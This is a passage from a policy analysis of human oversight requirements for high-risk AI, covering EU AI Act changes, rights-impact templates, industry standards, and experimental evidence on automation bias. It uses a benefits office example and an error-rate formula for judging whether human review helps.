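The Omnibus also softened the general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This change matters less for the overseers of high-risk systems, because Article 26 still requires them to have the necessary competence and training. At the benefits office, the softer rule covers both a receptionist who uses a chatbot and the caseworker who reviews refusals, but only the caseworker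 must also meet the Article 26 requirement.

The largest practical change was a delay to the high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records that the amendments appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, just before those rules were due to apply on 2 August. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Parliament and the Council said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and national authorities were being set up slowly.

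Some systems may have even longer to comply. If at least one unit of a system was lawfully on the market or in service before the deadline, further units of the same type and model can get a grace period as long as the design stays the same. The benefits office could therefore buy software in 2028 that its supplier first sold in 2026, and both might argue that the new duties do not yet apply.

### Whether a caseworker takes a system out of the high-risk class

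All of these duties apply only to high-risk systems. A supplier might argue that the benefits software is not high-risk, because it only advises a caseworker, who makes the final decision.

The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on classification shortly after a political agreement of 7 May 2026 on the new deadlines. The part on listed uses is 148 pages long, according to another firm, Alston & Bird, and covers areas such as biometrics, employment and law enforcement. Guidelines can explain the Act but cannot override it, and the Act's own wording largely answers the supplier.

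Under Article 14, automation bias is a particular concern for high-risk systems that provide "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons". Article 26 requires deployers to inform people about listed high-risk systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions" about them. Both provisions cover high-risk systems that assist human decision-makers, so having a human make the decision is not enough by itself to take a system out of the high-risk class.

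Article 6(3) provides a narrower exemption for a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human's assessment. Software that sorts incoming applications by postcode could qualify. A supplier would find it much harder to claim the exemption for software that recommends refusing an applicant, because that software evaluates what the caseworker is supposed to decide. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses their personal data to evaluate things such as their finances or behaviour.

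The human's role can still affect borderline cases, because one consideration is whether the system materially influences the outcome. This resembles the American dispute over "principal basis" from the previous section. A supplier might say that its tool only highlights passages in an application for the caseworker. If caseworkers refuse 95% of applicants with several red highlights and 5% of the rest, the highlights may well be influencing the decisions, or they may be accurate. Telling the two apart would take an experiment in which some caseworkers work without the tool.

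The provider makes the first judgement and has to document its reasons before putting the system on the market. The Omnibus keeps this duty but simplifies the registration of exempt systems. National authorities can request the document. When the provider writes it, no caseworker has used the product in the office, so the provider has to predict how much people will defer to it.

### Three templates already in use

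Without waiting for the European Commission, the Catalan data protection authority, the Dutch government and the Ontario Human Rights Commission have each issued a form for assessing an algorithm's effect on rights. The three forms differ in how they approach oversight.

The Catalan form from DPD en xarxa, which doubles as a data protection assessment, opens with boxes to tick on whether the processing incorporates AI, whether the AI could affect anyone's fundamental rights, and whether less intrusive methods could produce the same results. The benefits office can answer each question with a yes or a no, but the form also requires a detailed description of the processing and its context.

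A caseworker's part in a refusal bears directly on one heading in the Catalan form, "Right not to be subject to automated decisions". The heading stands near the end of a list of data protection controls, after the rights to have data corrected, erased or moved. The thinnest answer the office could offer would be:

> The right is not affected, because a caseworker approves every refusal.

That description could be accurate even if the caseworker never opened a file. It also has the defect Baum and Laux identified, because it treats a person's position in the process as proof that the person exercises judgement.

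The fundamental rights part occupies the last five of the form's 64 pages. It starts with a planning questionnaire, followed by tables for the probability of harm, people's exposure to it, its gravity, and the effort they would need to overcome it and reverse its effects. The tables feed into ratings for likelihood, severity and overall risk. In October 2026 the authority also released a free desktop tool that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

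The quality of oversight should affect at least one of these ratings. Suppose ten of the 200 recommended refusals each day are wrong. If caseworkers catch eight, two people a day wrongly lose a benefit, but if they catch only one, nine people do. An office that has never measured its detection rate cannot know which figure is closer, but it can still rate the probability as low and cite its caseworkers as the reason. The office can complete the matrix with an estimate, although evidence would make the rating much more informative.

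The Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment is more direct about human oversight. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote the 2021 version as a guide for discussion among officials from different fields. In the part on implementation, officials have to explain what role people play in decisions based on the algorithm's output and how the organisation enables them to decide responsibly. Officials also have to say whether the organisation has enough qualified staff, now and in future, to manage, review and adjust the algorithm.

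The first question calls for a description, and the second can be answered with a yes. A minimal response from the benefits office might be:

> Caseworkers take the final decision on every application and have received training in the system. Yes, we have enough qualified staff.

The wording about enabling people to decide responsibly is broad enough to cover time, documents and freedom from pressure, so a good chair could use it to start a serious discussion. Someone might ask how many files each caseworker handles, and the office would have to find out. But "training" would be enough as a written answer. The staffing question covers only people who can look after the algorithm, so an office with three good data specialists could honestly answer yes while its caseworkers were overwhelmed.

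Ontario's form is based on human rights law, and the province's Human Rights Commission developed it with the Law Commission of Ontario. The first part mainly covers discrimination, including whether a system treats groups differently and whether the organisation can justify the difference. The second covers the organisation's response, including internal procedures, consultation, testing and review.

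This focus calls for a different kind of overseer. A caseworker who reads one file at a time may judge each refusal reasonable and never notice that disabled applicants lose their benefits twice as often as others. Someone has to compare results across hundreds of cases, which makes that person an asynchronous overseer in Baum and Laux's terms. The office could respond to the part on procedures and review with very little:

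> Our equality committee reviews the system every year and will address any concerns.

This describes a procedure without showing that it works. It leaves out who will collect the refusal rates, how large a difference would prompt action, and whether the committee can suspend the system. To address the testing part properly, an office could, for example, report refusal rates for each group before and after caseworkers reviewed the recommendations. If the gap between groups stayed the same, the caseworkers would not be correcting it.

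Such figures would still not reveal every mistake. If a system wrongly refused 5% of applicants in every group, the figures would show no difference between groups, and the office would need its caseworkers to find the errors by checking the applicants' documents.

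## What standards and company templates ask about oversight

Standards bodies and companies also write templates, which an organisation can adopt even where no law requires an assessment. The wording is often general because it has to suit uses as different as hospital care and spell checking. The most demanding oversight requirement in this group is a test that Microsoft set for its own products in 2022, but Microsoft put it in a separate internal standard rather than in its impact assessment template.

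### The international standards and the NIST framework

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42005, their guidance on AI impact assessment, in May 2025. ISO (2025) intends it for organisations of any size in any sector and recommends assessing a system throughout its life, from design to monitoring after launch.

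The full text of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) is behind a paywall, but the free preview includes the contents list. No clause or annex has human oversight in its title. The clauses cover topics such as intended uses, data, the deployment environment, the people affected, system failures and measures to address harms. Oversight could come up under several of these, most likely the measures. Annex E is a seven-page example of a template, but an applicant would have to buy the standard to find out whether the template has a question about caseworkers.

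ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, is a standard for managing AI across an organisation. According to Bogucka and colleagues, it requires the organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and societies. ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to do this assessment, and its Annex A covers using the two standards together. An auditor who checked the benefits office against ISO/IEC 42001 should therefore expect to find an impact assessment, but it is much less certain that they would expect it to cover the caseworkers' workload.

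A separate international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, deals only with oversight. DIN, the German standards institute, lists it in the notice *Information technology* (2025), with comments open until 16 February 2026.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes its AI Risk Management Framework free of charge. The framework is voluntary and lists outcomes for an organisation to achieve, grouped under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Three outcomes in the 2023 version bear directly on oversight:

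- Under Govern, policies set out who is responsible for overseeing AI systems and how people and AI work together.
- Under Map, the organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight.
- Under Manage, it has ways to override or switch off a system that departs from its intended use, and staff know who is responsible for doing so.

The Map outcome goes further than most forms because the organisation has to assess its oversight as well as describe it. But NIST sets no measure or pass mark, so the benefits office could test whether its caseworkers catch known mistakes, or it could just discuss its oversight in a meeting.

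### The European draft standard

Article 14 of the EU AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German edition of the European draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, lists an earlier project that covered logging, transparency and human oversight in one document. DIN published the separate draft on human oversight on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The committee must address those comments before it can adopt a final text.

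This draft is also paywalled, at €105.20 or more, but DIN publishes the contents list. The headings are far more specific than the questions in most templates. They cover "reaction timeframe", "overload and conflict", testing for automation bias, and cases where it is not technically possible for people to intervene in real time. The draft also treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. Software could easily allow one of these and not the others. In the benefits office, a caseworker might disregard a recommendation by deciding from the file alone, override it by changing a refusal to a grant, or reverse it after the letter has gone out.

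Headings show what the drafters considered, but not how strict the requirements are. The heading "overload and conflict", for example, might cover a maximum workload or only an instruction to think about workload.

The draft standard is primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it would apply mainly to the benefits office's supplier. It could still affect the office's FRIA through the supplier's instructions for use. If the final standard required suppliers to state a maximum caseload in those instructions, the office would find it harder to leave caseloads out of its answer.

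### Microsoft's template

Microsoft (2022) published its *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* in June 2022. Product teams complete it early in a system's development, and reviewers must approve it before development begins.

Microsoft's impact assessment form includes a question about who is responsible for "troubleshooting, managing, operating, overseeing, and controlling the system", and what each of them has to do. Microsoft's (2022) guide to the form gives a model answer for an imaginary hospital system that predicts how long patients will stay, so that staff can allocate beds. The answer names the hospital administrators and their development team, who oversee daily operations and fix problems. The guide lists the staff who read the predictions and allocate beds under a different heading, as people who use the outputs to make decisions.

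This division is odd because a nurse is more likely than a developer to notice that a patient will not be well enough to leave on the predicted day. The benefits office could follow the model answer by naming its IT manager without mentioning a caseworker.

Another question is about the role of humans. The team ticks one of five descriptions, which in simplified form are:

- People fix faults when the system alerts them, but do not otherwise oversee it.
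- The system automates most of the work, and an administrator can configure it to hand some cases to people.
- The system automates most of the work and always hands over cases below a confidence threshold.
- People can intervene before the system acts, but it goes ahead if they do nothing.
- The system does not go ahead until a person approves.

The last option puts a human in the loop, and the one before it puts a human on the loop. Under the other three, people mainly see what the system flags. Suppose the benefits software sends caseworkers only the refusals in which it has less than 80% confidence. If it misreads a payslip and refuses the claim with 95% confidence, no caseworker will see the case. Someone reading the form could not tell from the tick how often this happens.

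Two neighbouring questions touch on whether people can notice mistakes and how much time they have. Teams rate the complexity of the task, and a simple task is one where people could easily identify the system's mistakes. They also rate the complexity of the deployment environment, and in a complex one "time and attention may be at a premium". A team that ticked "complex" for both would have good reason to doubt that its reviewers will catch mistakes, but the form doesn't require it to reconsider the role it has chosen for them.

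ISO/IEC 42005 has headings that closely match parts of Microsoft's form, including geographical areas and languages, deployment environment complexity, and sensitive and restricted uses. The drafters may have drawn on the form, but the standard's contents list has no equivalent of the form's question on the role of humans.

### The tests outside Microsoft's template

The oversight question comes from Goal A5 of Microsoft's internal rules for product teams, the *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (Microsoft, 2022). Microsoft tagged only the first of the goal's seven requirements for inclusion in the impact assessment. That requirement is to name the overseers and their responsibilities, and the other six are much stricter.

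The team has to identify what overseers need in order to interpret the system's behaviour, know when and how to override it, and remain aware of automation bias. It must then define a method, including metrics, for evaluating whether overseers can perform each oversight function "in realistic conditions of system use". It sets release criteria, runs the evaluation on a near-final version of the product and documents the results.

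For the benefits software, a team might decide that caseworkers in a trial must catch 18 of 20 known mistakes. If they caught only 14, the team would have to record the shortfall, but it could still release the software if it agreed with its reviewers on a plan for managing the gap until it closed. The impact assessment would identify the overseers but might not include their trial results.

The requirement is also more limited when Microsoft is not responsible for the oversight functions, which matters for software sold to others. The team then only has to give whoever is responsible guidance on evaluating those functions. Microsoft might test the "reject" button thoroughly and still have no say over whether the benefits office gives each caseworker 30 or 300 files a day.

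Microsoft has since rewritten the standard. The company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a new structure with one chapter for AI the company develops and, for the first time, another for third-party AI it deploys, plus extra requirements for particular cases, such as agents. In describing this structure, Microsoft does not mention whether the 2022 oversight tests still apply. The 2022 template appears to be the latest public version, and Microsoft offers an impact assessment template and guide on an undated web page, *Featured tools and processes*.

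### Questionnaires that trigger work

ServiceNow sells software that organisations use to manage their internal work, including AI compliance. Its *Assessment templates reference* lists seven questionnaires, including a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and an EU AI Act conformity assessment that covers human oversight. The reference describes the questionnaires but does not reproduce their oversight questions.

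The main difference from a paper form is that the software acts on each answer. ServiceNow's *Assessment templates* explains that the software compares the answer with rules the customer has set. If the answer matches a rule, the software attaches the relevant risks and control objectives to the assessment. After an analyst reviews the list and closes the assessment, the software creates risk and control records for the AI system. In ServiceNow's example, answering "yes" to a question about personal data brings up three control objectives and 19 risk statements.

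The software can record the level of human involvement as one of these answers. The benefits office could set a rule that if no person approves refusals, the software creates a control requiring staff to check a sample every week. Staff would then have to act on the answer, whereas an answer on paper may sit in a file until the next review.

But ServiceNow supplies no ready-made rules, so an office that wrote none would have little more than an electronic version of the paper form. The rules also depend on what staff enter. If they select "a person approves every refusal", the software will not create the weekly check, even if that person approves 200 refusals an hour.

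ServiceNow's customers remain responsible for their own legal compliance. The company aims to update its software for major new regulations within 12 to 18 months of their publication, so an office may have to adapt the FRIA questionnaire itself when the European Commission finishes the official template.

### A template designed with its users

Bogucka and colleagues built and evaluated a template in 2024. They started from the EU AI Act, the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and five existing templates, including Microsoft's and Canada's. Two compliance experts helped them organise this material into a first version. They then revised it with 14 AI practitioners and six more compliance experts, and stopped at the fifth version, when they were finding no significant new problems.

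To test the template, the team filled it in for an app that supports people in meetings. Eight practitioners from the company that developed the app and five compliance experts compared the resulting report with a more conventional one. They rated the new report as more complete for all three frameworks, with the lowest score for the EU AI Act. They found it only slightly more adaptable to different uses.

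This is better evidence than most templates have, but it only covers readers' opinions of a document. The conventional report had mostly the same content in a different layout, without the list of benefits, so the ratings probably reflect the layout and that list. The study did not examine whether completing the template improved anyone's oversight of the app.

The template's sources include Article 14, but none of its five sections is about human oversight. The sections cover only parts of the subject: monitoring under system components, the diversity and ethical skills of the overseeing teams, risks from human interaction, and the people responsible for governance. The benefits office could list automation bias as a human interaction risk and add a mitigation, but it would have to think of the problem itself.

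### Who reads the answers

A company's template mainly helps the company decide whether to release a product and, later, helps customers decide whether to buy it. Microsoft put Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, through its special review for sensitive uses before a limited release in March 2026 and a general release in June. Microsoft reports that users must approve any action that sends or modifies content, unless they gave permission in their original instructions. The published case study covers tests of how well the agent resists manipulation and keeps to its task, which help Microsoft decide whether the product is ready. It does not mention a test of whether users notice a bad action before they approve it.

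A regulator's template is meant to serve the people whom the system affects. Microsoft's form also covers those people. Teams have to list possible harms to them, and a system that could affect someone's welfare benefits needs the special review. The templates differ more in who can use the answers. An applicant can read a Canadian department's assessment and complain about it, and a European authority will be able to act on the assessments it receives, but a company has no general duty to disclose its own.

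Both kinds of form can also omit how many files a caseworker handles. Microsoft lists "enterprise customer" among its examples of who might oversee a system, so a product team could write that the customer oversees the benefits software. The office, as that customer, could write in its FRIA that caseworkers oversee the software according to the supplier's instructions. Each organisation would have relied on the other, and neither would have recorded the caseworkers' workload.

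### Flexible wording and auditable answers

General wording is useful when one template must cover many industries. Minutes spent per case is a useful figure in a benefits office, but it is irrelevant to a spelling checker, whose user sees each correction immediately. An air traffic controller may have only seconds to decide, so a fixed minimum of ten minutes would be unworkable. If every team had to report the same figures, many would enter meaningless numbers.

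The objection is that an auditor cannot fail a vague answer such as "trained staff oversee the system", because it would be true even if the staff approved everything. Two auditors could also reach different conclusions about the same office, since the wording sets no standard.

Microsoft's 2022 standard let each team choose a metric that suited its product, but the team had to define it, set a release criterion and record the result. An auditor could check all three without asking every industry the same question. The weakness is that the team sets its own criterion, so a regulator that borrowed the idea would need someone independent to judge whether catching 14 out of 20 mistakes is good enough.

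### The templates compared

The table shows how templates in use or in draft cover each of the six parts of oversight. "Evidence" means the organisation has to test the part and record the results. "Description" means a written account or a ticked box is enough. "Absent" means no question specifically addresses the part, although a careful organisation might mention it anyway.

Some marks in the table required judgement. The FRIA's marks for person, information and power are all based on one question about implementing the supplier's oversight measures. The table leaves out ISO/IEC's example template, which is paywalled, and ServiceNow's questionnaires, whose documentation does not show the oversight questions.

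Time is absent throughout, although Microsoft's tests might cover it indirectly if "realistic conditions" included a realistic workload.

| Template | Trigger | Person | Information | Time | Power to intervene | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's AIA, with its directive | Description | Description | Absent | Absent | Description | Description |
| Australia's assessment tool | Absent | Description | Absent | Absent | Description | Absent |
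| EU FRIA (Article 27) | Description | Description | Description | Absent | Description | Absent |
| Catalan form | Description | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Dutch assessment | Description | Description | Absent | Absent | Description | Absent |
| Ontario's form | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Description |
| Microsoft's 2022 template alone | Description | Description | Description | Absent | Description | Absent |
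| Microsoft's template with its 2022 standard | Description | Description | Evidence | Absent | Evidence | Evidence |
| Bogucka and colleagues' template | Absent | Description | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

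## How automation bias weakens a reviewer's power to override

Most templates treat the power to override a system as a form of oversight, but a caseworker with a working "reject" button and permission to use it may still approve a wrong refusal. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, warns that human review depends on people checking AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. Automation bias is one reason reviewers fail to reject wrong recommendations. People also reject correct recommendations, so a reviewer can add errors as well as remove them.

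### Why people stop checking

The idea is older than modern AI and comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate whatever they can and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching something for long when almost nothing happens. They also lose the skills needed to take over because they no longer practise them. A caseworker who once calculated entitlements by hand may be slower to spot an error after two years of approving the software's figures.

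*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a simulated flight task in which some participants had an automated aid that was usually right and others had only their instruments. Those with the aid missed more events when it failed to flag them (omission errors). Many also followed its wrong instructions when their instruments showed something else (commission errors).

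In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explained both errors through attention. People with several tasks shift their attention from a system that seldom fails to their other work. This is often sensible. A caseworker with 33 files to finish gains little from rechecking sums that have been right for months, but without rechecking can miss a new error.

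Better systems can therefore be harder to supervise. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose 2% of the benefits office's 200 recommended refusals a day are wrong. The six caseworkers would share four wrong refusals a day, so each would see one about every day and a half, after dozens of correct ones.

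Experiments seldom reproduce such rare errors, because researchers need enough errors to count. In several of the recent studies below, the advice was wrong about half the time. Detection rates in such studies are probably higher than they would be in an office where one recommendation in 50 is wrong.

### The recommendation as a starting point

Even an attentive reviewer does not judge the case afresh after seeing a recommendation. Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from the first figure they see and often adjust it too little.

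In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured automation bias in 28 pathology professionals, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI estimate on the screen. About half the AI's estimates were very accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors.

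In a statistical model of the final answers, the participant's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate 0.44. A pathologist who first estimated 20% tumour cells and then saw the AI predict 40% would typically end up near 29%. This could matter for the patient, because one type of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells to be reliable. If the true figure was 20%, the AI would have moved a correct judgement to the wrong side of that threshold.

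Rosbach and colleagues counted how often that happened. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI, going from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times. The paper's "automation bias rate" of 7% is those 38 cases as a share of all 560 assisted estimates. The AI was right in many of the 560, so the rate among its wrong predictions must be higher.

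The AI still helped on average, as the typical error fell from about 14 percentage points to about 12. Some of the 38 reversals would probably have happened without it, because a person who says 24% one week may well say 26% two weeks later. Nobody repeated the task unaided, so the number of such reversals is unknown.

Participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. The number of harmful reversals was the same with and without it, at 19 out of 280. But the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown, and harmful reversals left participants further from the truth (28 points off, compared with 19). These numbers are small, and a countdown is not much like a backlog of files.

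### The effort of disagreeing

A reviewer can usually agree with a system in one click, but to disagree they may have to find the right answer, type it in and explain it to a manager. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra work.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that were presented as extracted by an AI from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted the errors. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the correct one.

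The people with the extra step missed more real errors but rejected fewer correct figures. Overall, they were right slightly more often (68% of the time, against 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. If the benefits office required a written reason for every override, it might likewise lose some good overrides and avoid some bad ones. Whether the requirement helped overall would depend on how many there were of each.

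Beck and colleagues also varied the pay and the order of the errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no consistent effect. It also made no difference whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, which counts against the idea that early correct output quickly makes people too trusting. But each person checked only ten tables, so the experiment could not show what happens after months of correct output. Participants' attitudes made more difference. Those who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

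The kind of error mattered most. Participants caught 82% of figures with a garbled digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to recognise. A caseworker might similarly spot a mistyped income but miss a misapplied eligibility rule. An office that tested its reviewers only on typing mistakes would therefore overestimate how many errors they catch.

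### How often people follow wrong advice

Training and background seem to matter, though it is hard to say how much. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to look at the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail and decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst. The advice could be wrong, and participants could change their answer after receiving it.

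The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516) and the public in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). These totals match the number of easier trials in which participants got AI advice, so they seem to include trials where the advice was right and this mistake was impossible. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views on AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

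The cadets made the mistake less than half as often on either measure. They also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Military education may explain these differences, but the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI. Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the cause.

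Doctors who use language models can follow wrong advice too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. One group was offered error-free suggestions, while the other was offered suggestions with errors that the researchers had deliberately put into three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician.

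Doctors with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose suggestions included errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones would be about 28 points.

But no group worked without AI, so we can't tell how the doctors would have done alone. The trial shows only that bad advice leads to worse diagnoses than good advice, which would be true even if the doctors used the advice sensibly.

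*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison that the Pakistani trial lacks. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions unaided, then saw a language model's answers with cited sources and could revise their own. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of those cases and gave it up in 17.

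Physicians kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a cited source supported the model's answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they did not. Since the physicians judged the sources themselves, some may have read a source as supportive because they already found the model's answer convincing. Still, a reviewer may find it harder to reject a refusal shown with a highlighted line from a payslip than one shown without evidence, even if the software has misread that line.

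### Experts on familiar tasks, and good advice that people reject

The evidence for automation bias is weaker among people doing their own jobs. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the positive results came from paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. All four negative results came from experts doing realistic work. Three other studies of experts on realistic tasks found the bias, but it was much weaker.

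The groups in the survey add up to ten positive studies rather than nine, so the pattern is more useful than the exact count. The pattern is plausible because an online worker who earns the same for each task has good reason to hurry, while a caseworker knows the rules and may care about the applicant. But a caseworker with a daily target also has a reason to hurry, and an experiment that gives a motivated expert a handful of cases leaves out that pressure.

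People also ignore correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *Automation bias in the AI Act* notes that scientists do not yet fully understand how this aversion interacts with automation bias. A warning about over-reliance could conceivably make a sceptical caseworker's decisions worse.

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, one of the correct figures looked wrong to anyone who did not know that emissions from purchased electricity can be counted in two ways. Only 21% of participants accepted the figure, and the other 79% wrongly overrode it.

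Trusting a machine too little can be as serious as trusting it too much. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The West Point study doesn't clearly show how often people reject good advice. It reports algorithm aversion in 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the public's. But the advice was right in only about half of the trials, so those figures would mean people rejected nearly all the good advice. The figures probably include trials in which participants had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

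In Chanda and colleagues' data, when physicians started with a wrong answer and the model had the right one, they adopted the model's answer in 110 of 171 cases and stayed wrong in the other 61.

### When review reduces errors

Whether review helps depends on three rates:

- *e*, the system's error rate: the share of its outputs that are wrong
- *d*, the detection rate: the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch
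- *f*, the wrongful override rate: the share of correct outputs that reviewers reject

After review, two kinds of error remain. Reviewers miss a share (1 − *d*) of the wrong outputs, which leaves *e*(1 − *d*). They also spoil a share *f* of the correct outputs, which adds (1 − *e*)*f*. So:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without review, the error rate would be *e*. Review therefore reduces errors only if the reviewers fix more than they spoil:

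*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose the benefits software makes 1,000 recommendations and 2% of them are wrong. The caseworkers catch 60% of the wrong ones and reject 3% of the right ones. They correct 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations and miss 8, but they also turn about 29 of the 980 right ones into errors. The office ends up with about 37 errors, compared with 20 if the caseworkers had accepted every recommendation.

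Those caseworkers are not obviously careless, since they catch most of the system's mistakes and accept 97% of its correct recommendations. But there are 49 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so even a small rate of wrongful overrides produces many errors. If they caught all 20 mistakes but still rejected 3% of the correct recommendations, the office would have 29 errors, more than it started with. If they caught 60% of the mistakes, review would reduce errors only if they rejected less than about 1.2% of the correct recommendations.

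The same caseworkers would be valuable with a system that made more errors. The table keeps *d* at 60% and *f* at 3% and changes only the system's error rate.

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors missed | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 29 | 37 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 29 | 49 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 27 | 67 |
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 24 | 104 |

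Review does more harm than good when the software's error rate is below about 4.8%. An office could therefore introduce review when its software was poor, keep it after an upgrade, and not notice that the error rate had fallen below that point.

The formula assumes that each decision has only two possible outcomes and that reviewers correct every error they catch, but neither is always true. A caseworker might see that a benefit calculation is wrong and replace it with another wrong amount, leaving more errors than the formula gives. The formula also treats the three rates as fixed, although reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer.

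The example also assumes that all errors are equally bad, which many people would reject for benefits decisions. If the 1,000 recommendations are all refusals, each mistake the caseworkers catch saves an eligible person from losing their income, while each wrongful override pays someone who does not qualify. In the example, the caseworkers prevent 12 wrongful refusals but make 29 wrongful payments. An office that considers a wrongful refusal at least two and a half times as bad as a wrongful payment should keep the review, even though it increases the total number of errors. This is a value judgement, but the office can only make it if it knows how many errors of each kind the review prevents and causes.

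### The formula applied to doctors

Two of the recent medical studies contain enough data to calculate all three rates. One is Chanda and colleagues' study of dermatology questions. The other is a randomised crossover trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), in which eight pathologists diagnosed the same 658 cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart.

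The rates for *d* and *f* below follow from the published counts. A wrongful override is any case in which a doctor saw a correct AI answer and still gave a wrong one, even if the doctor was sticking to an earlier opinion.

| | Lung pathology trial | Dermatology study |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' error rate without AI | 16.8% | 29.2% |
| AI's error rate (*e*) | 2.3% (120 of 5,264) | 12.5% (92 of 736) |
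| Detection rate (*d*) | 21.7% (26 of 120) | 33.7% (31 of 92) |
| Wrongful override rate (*f*) | 6.7% (344 of 5,144) | 10.4% (67 of 644) |
| Doctors' error rate with AI | 8.3% | 17.4% |

In both studies, doctors did much better with the AI than without it, but their final answers were worse than the AI's own. The pathologists corrected 26 of the AI's mistakes and added 344 of their own. Comparing doctors with and without AI would make this result look like a success, even though the doctors were a poor check on the AI. An impact assessment needs to compare the reviewer's final answers with the AI's own, because its oversight section is about the human as a safeguard.

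Automation bias explains only part of the low detection rates. In the lung trial, the pathologists gave the correct diagnosis in 34 of those same 120 readings when they worked without AI, and in 26 when they saw the AI's wrong answer. So the advice accounts for a net loss of eight correct diagnoses, and most of the other misses were in cases that the pathologists also got wrong alone. Cases that software gets wrong are often hard for people too, which limits what even an unbiased reviewer can catch.

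An obvious response is to remove the reviewer. Medical Economics reports on an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, which argues that where AI alone consistently beats humans alone, it also beats humans and AI working together. Both studies fit that pattern, but they may overstate the AI's accuracy. The dermatology questions came from existing test sets, which the model could have seen in training. Llama 4 with the same search tool was right only 62% of the time on recent case reports that it could not have seen and that required free-text answers instead of multiple choice. The lung model also did far worse on a task outside the trial, predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. It was wrong for 103 of 386 patients, which would leave reviewers many more errors to catch.

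Using a rate from one setting in another would therefore be a mistake. The benefits office needs its own values of *e*, *d* and *f*, and has to measure them again when the software, the caseworkers or the applicants change.

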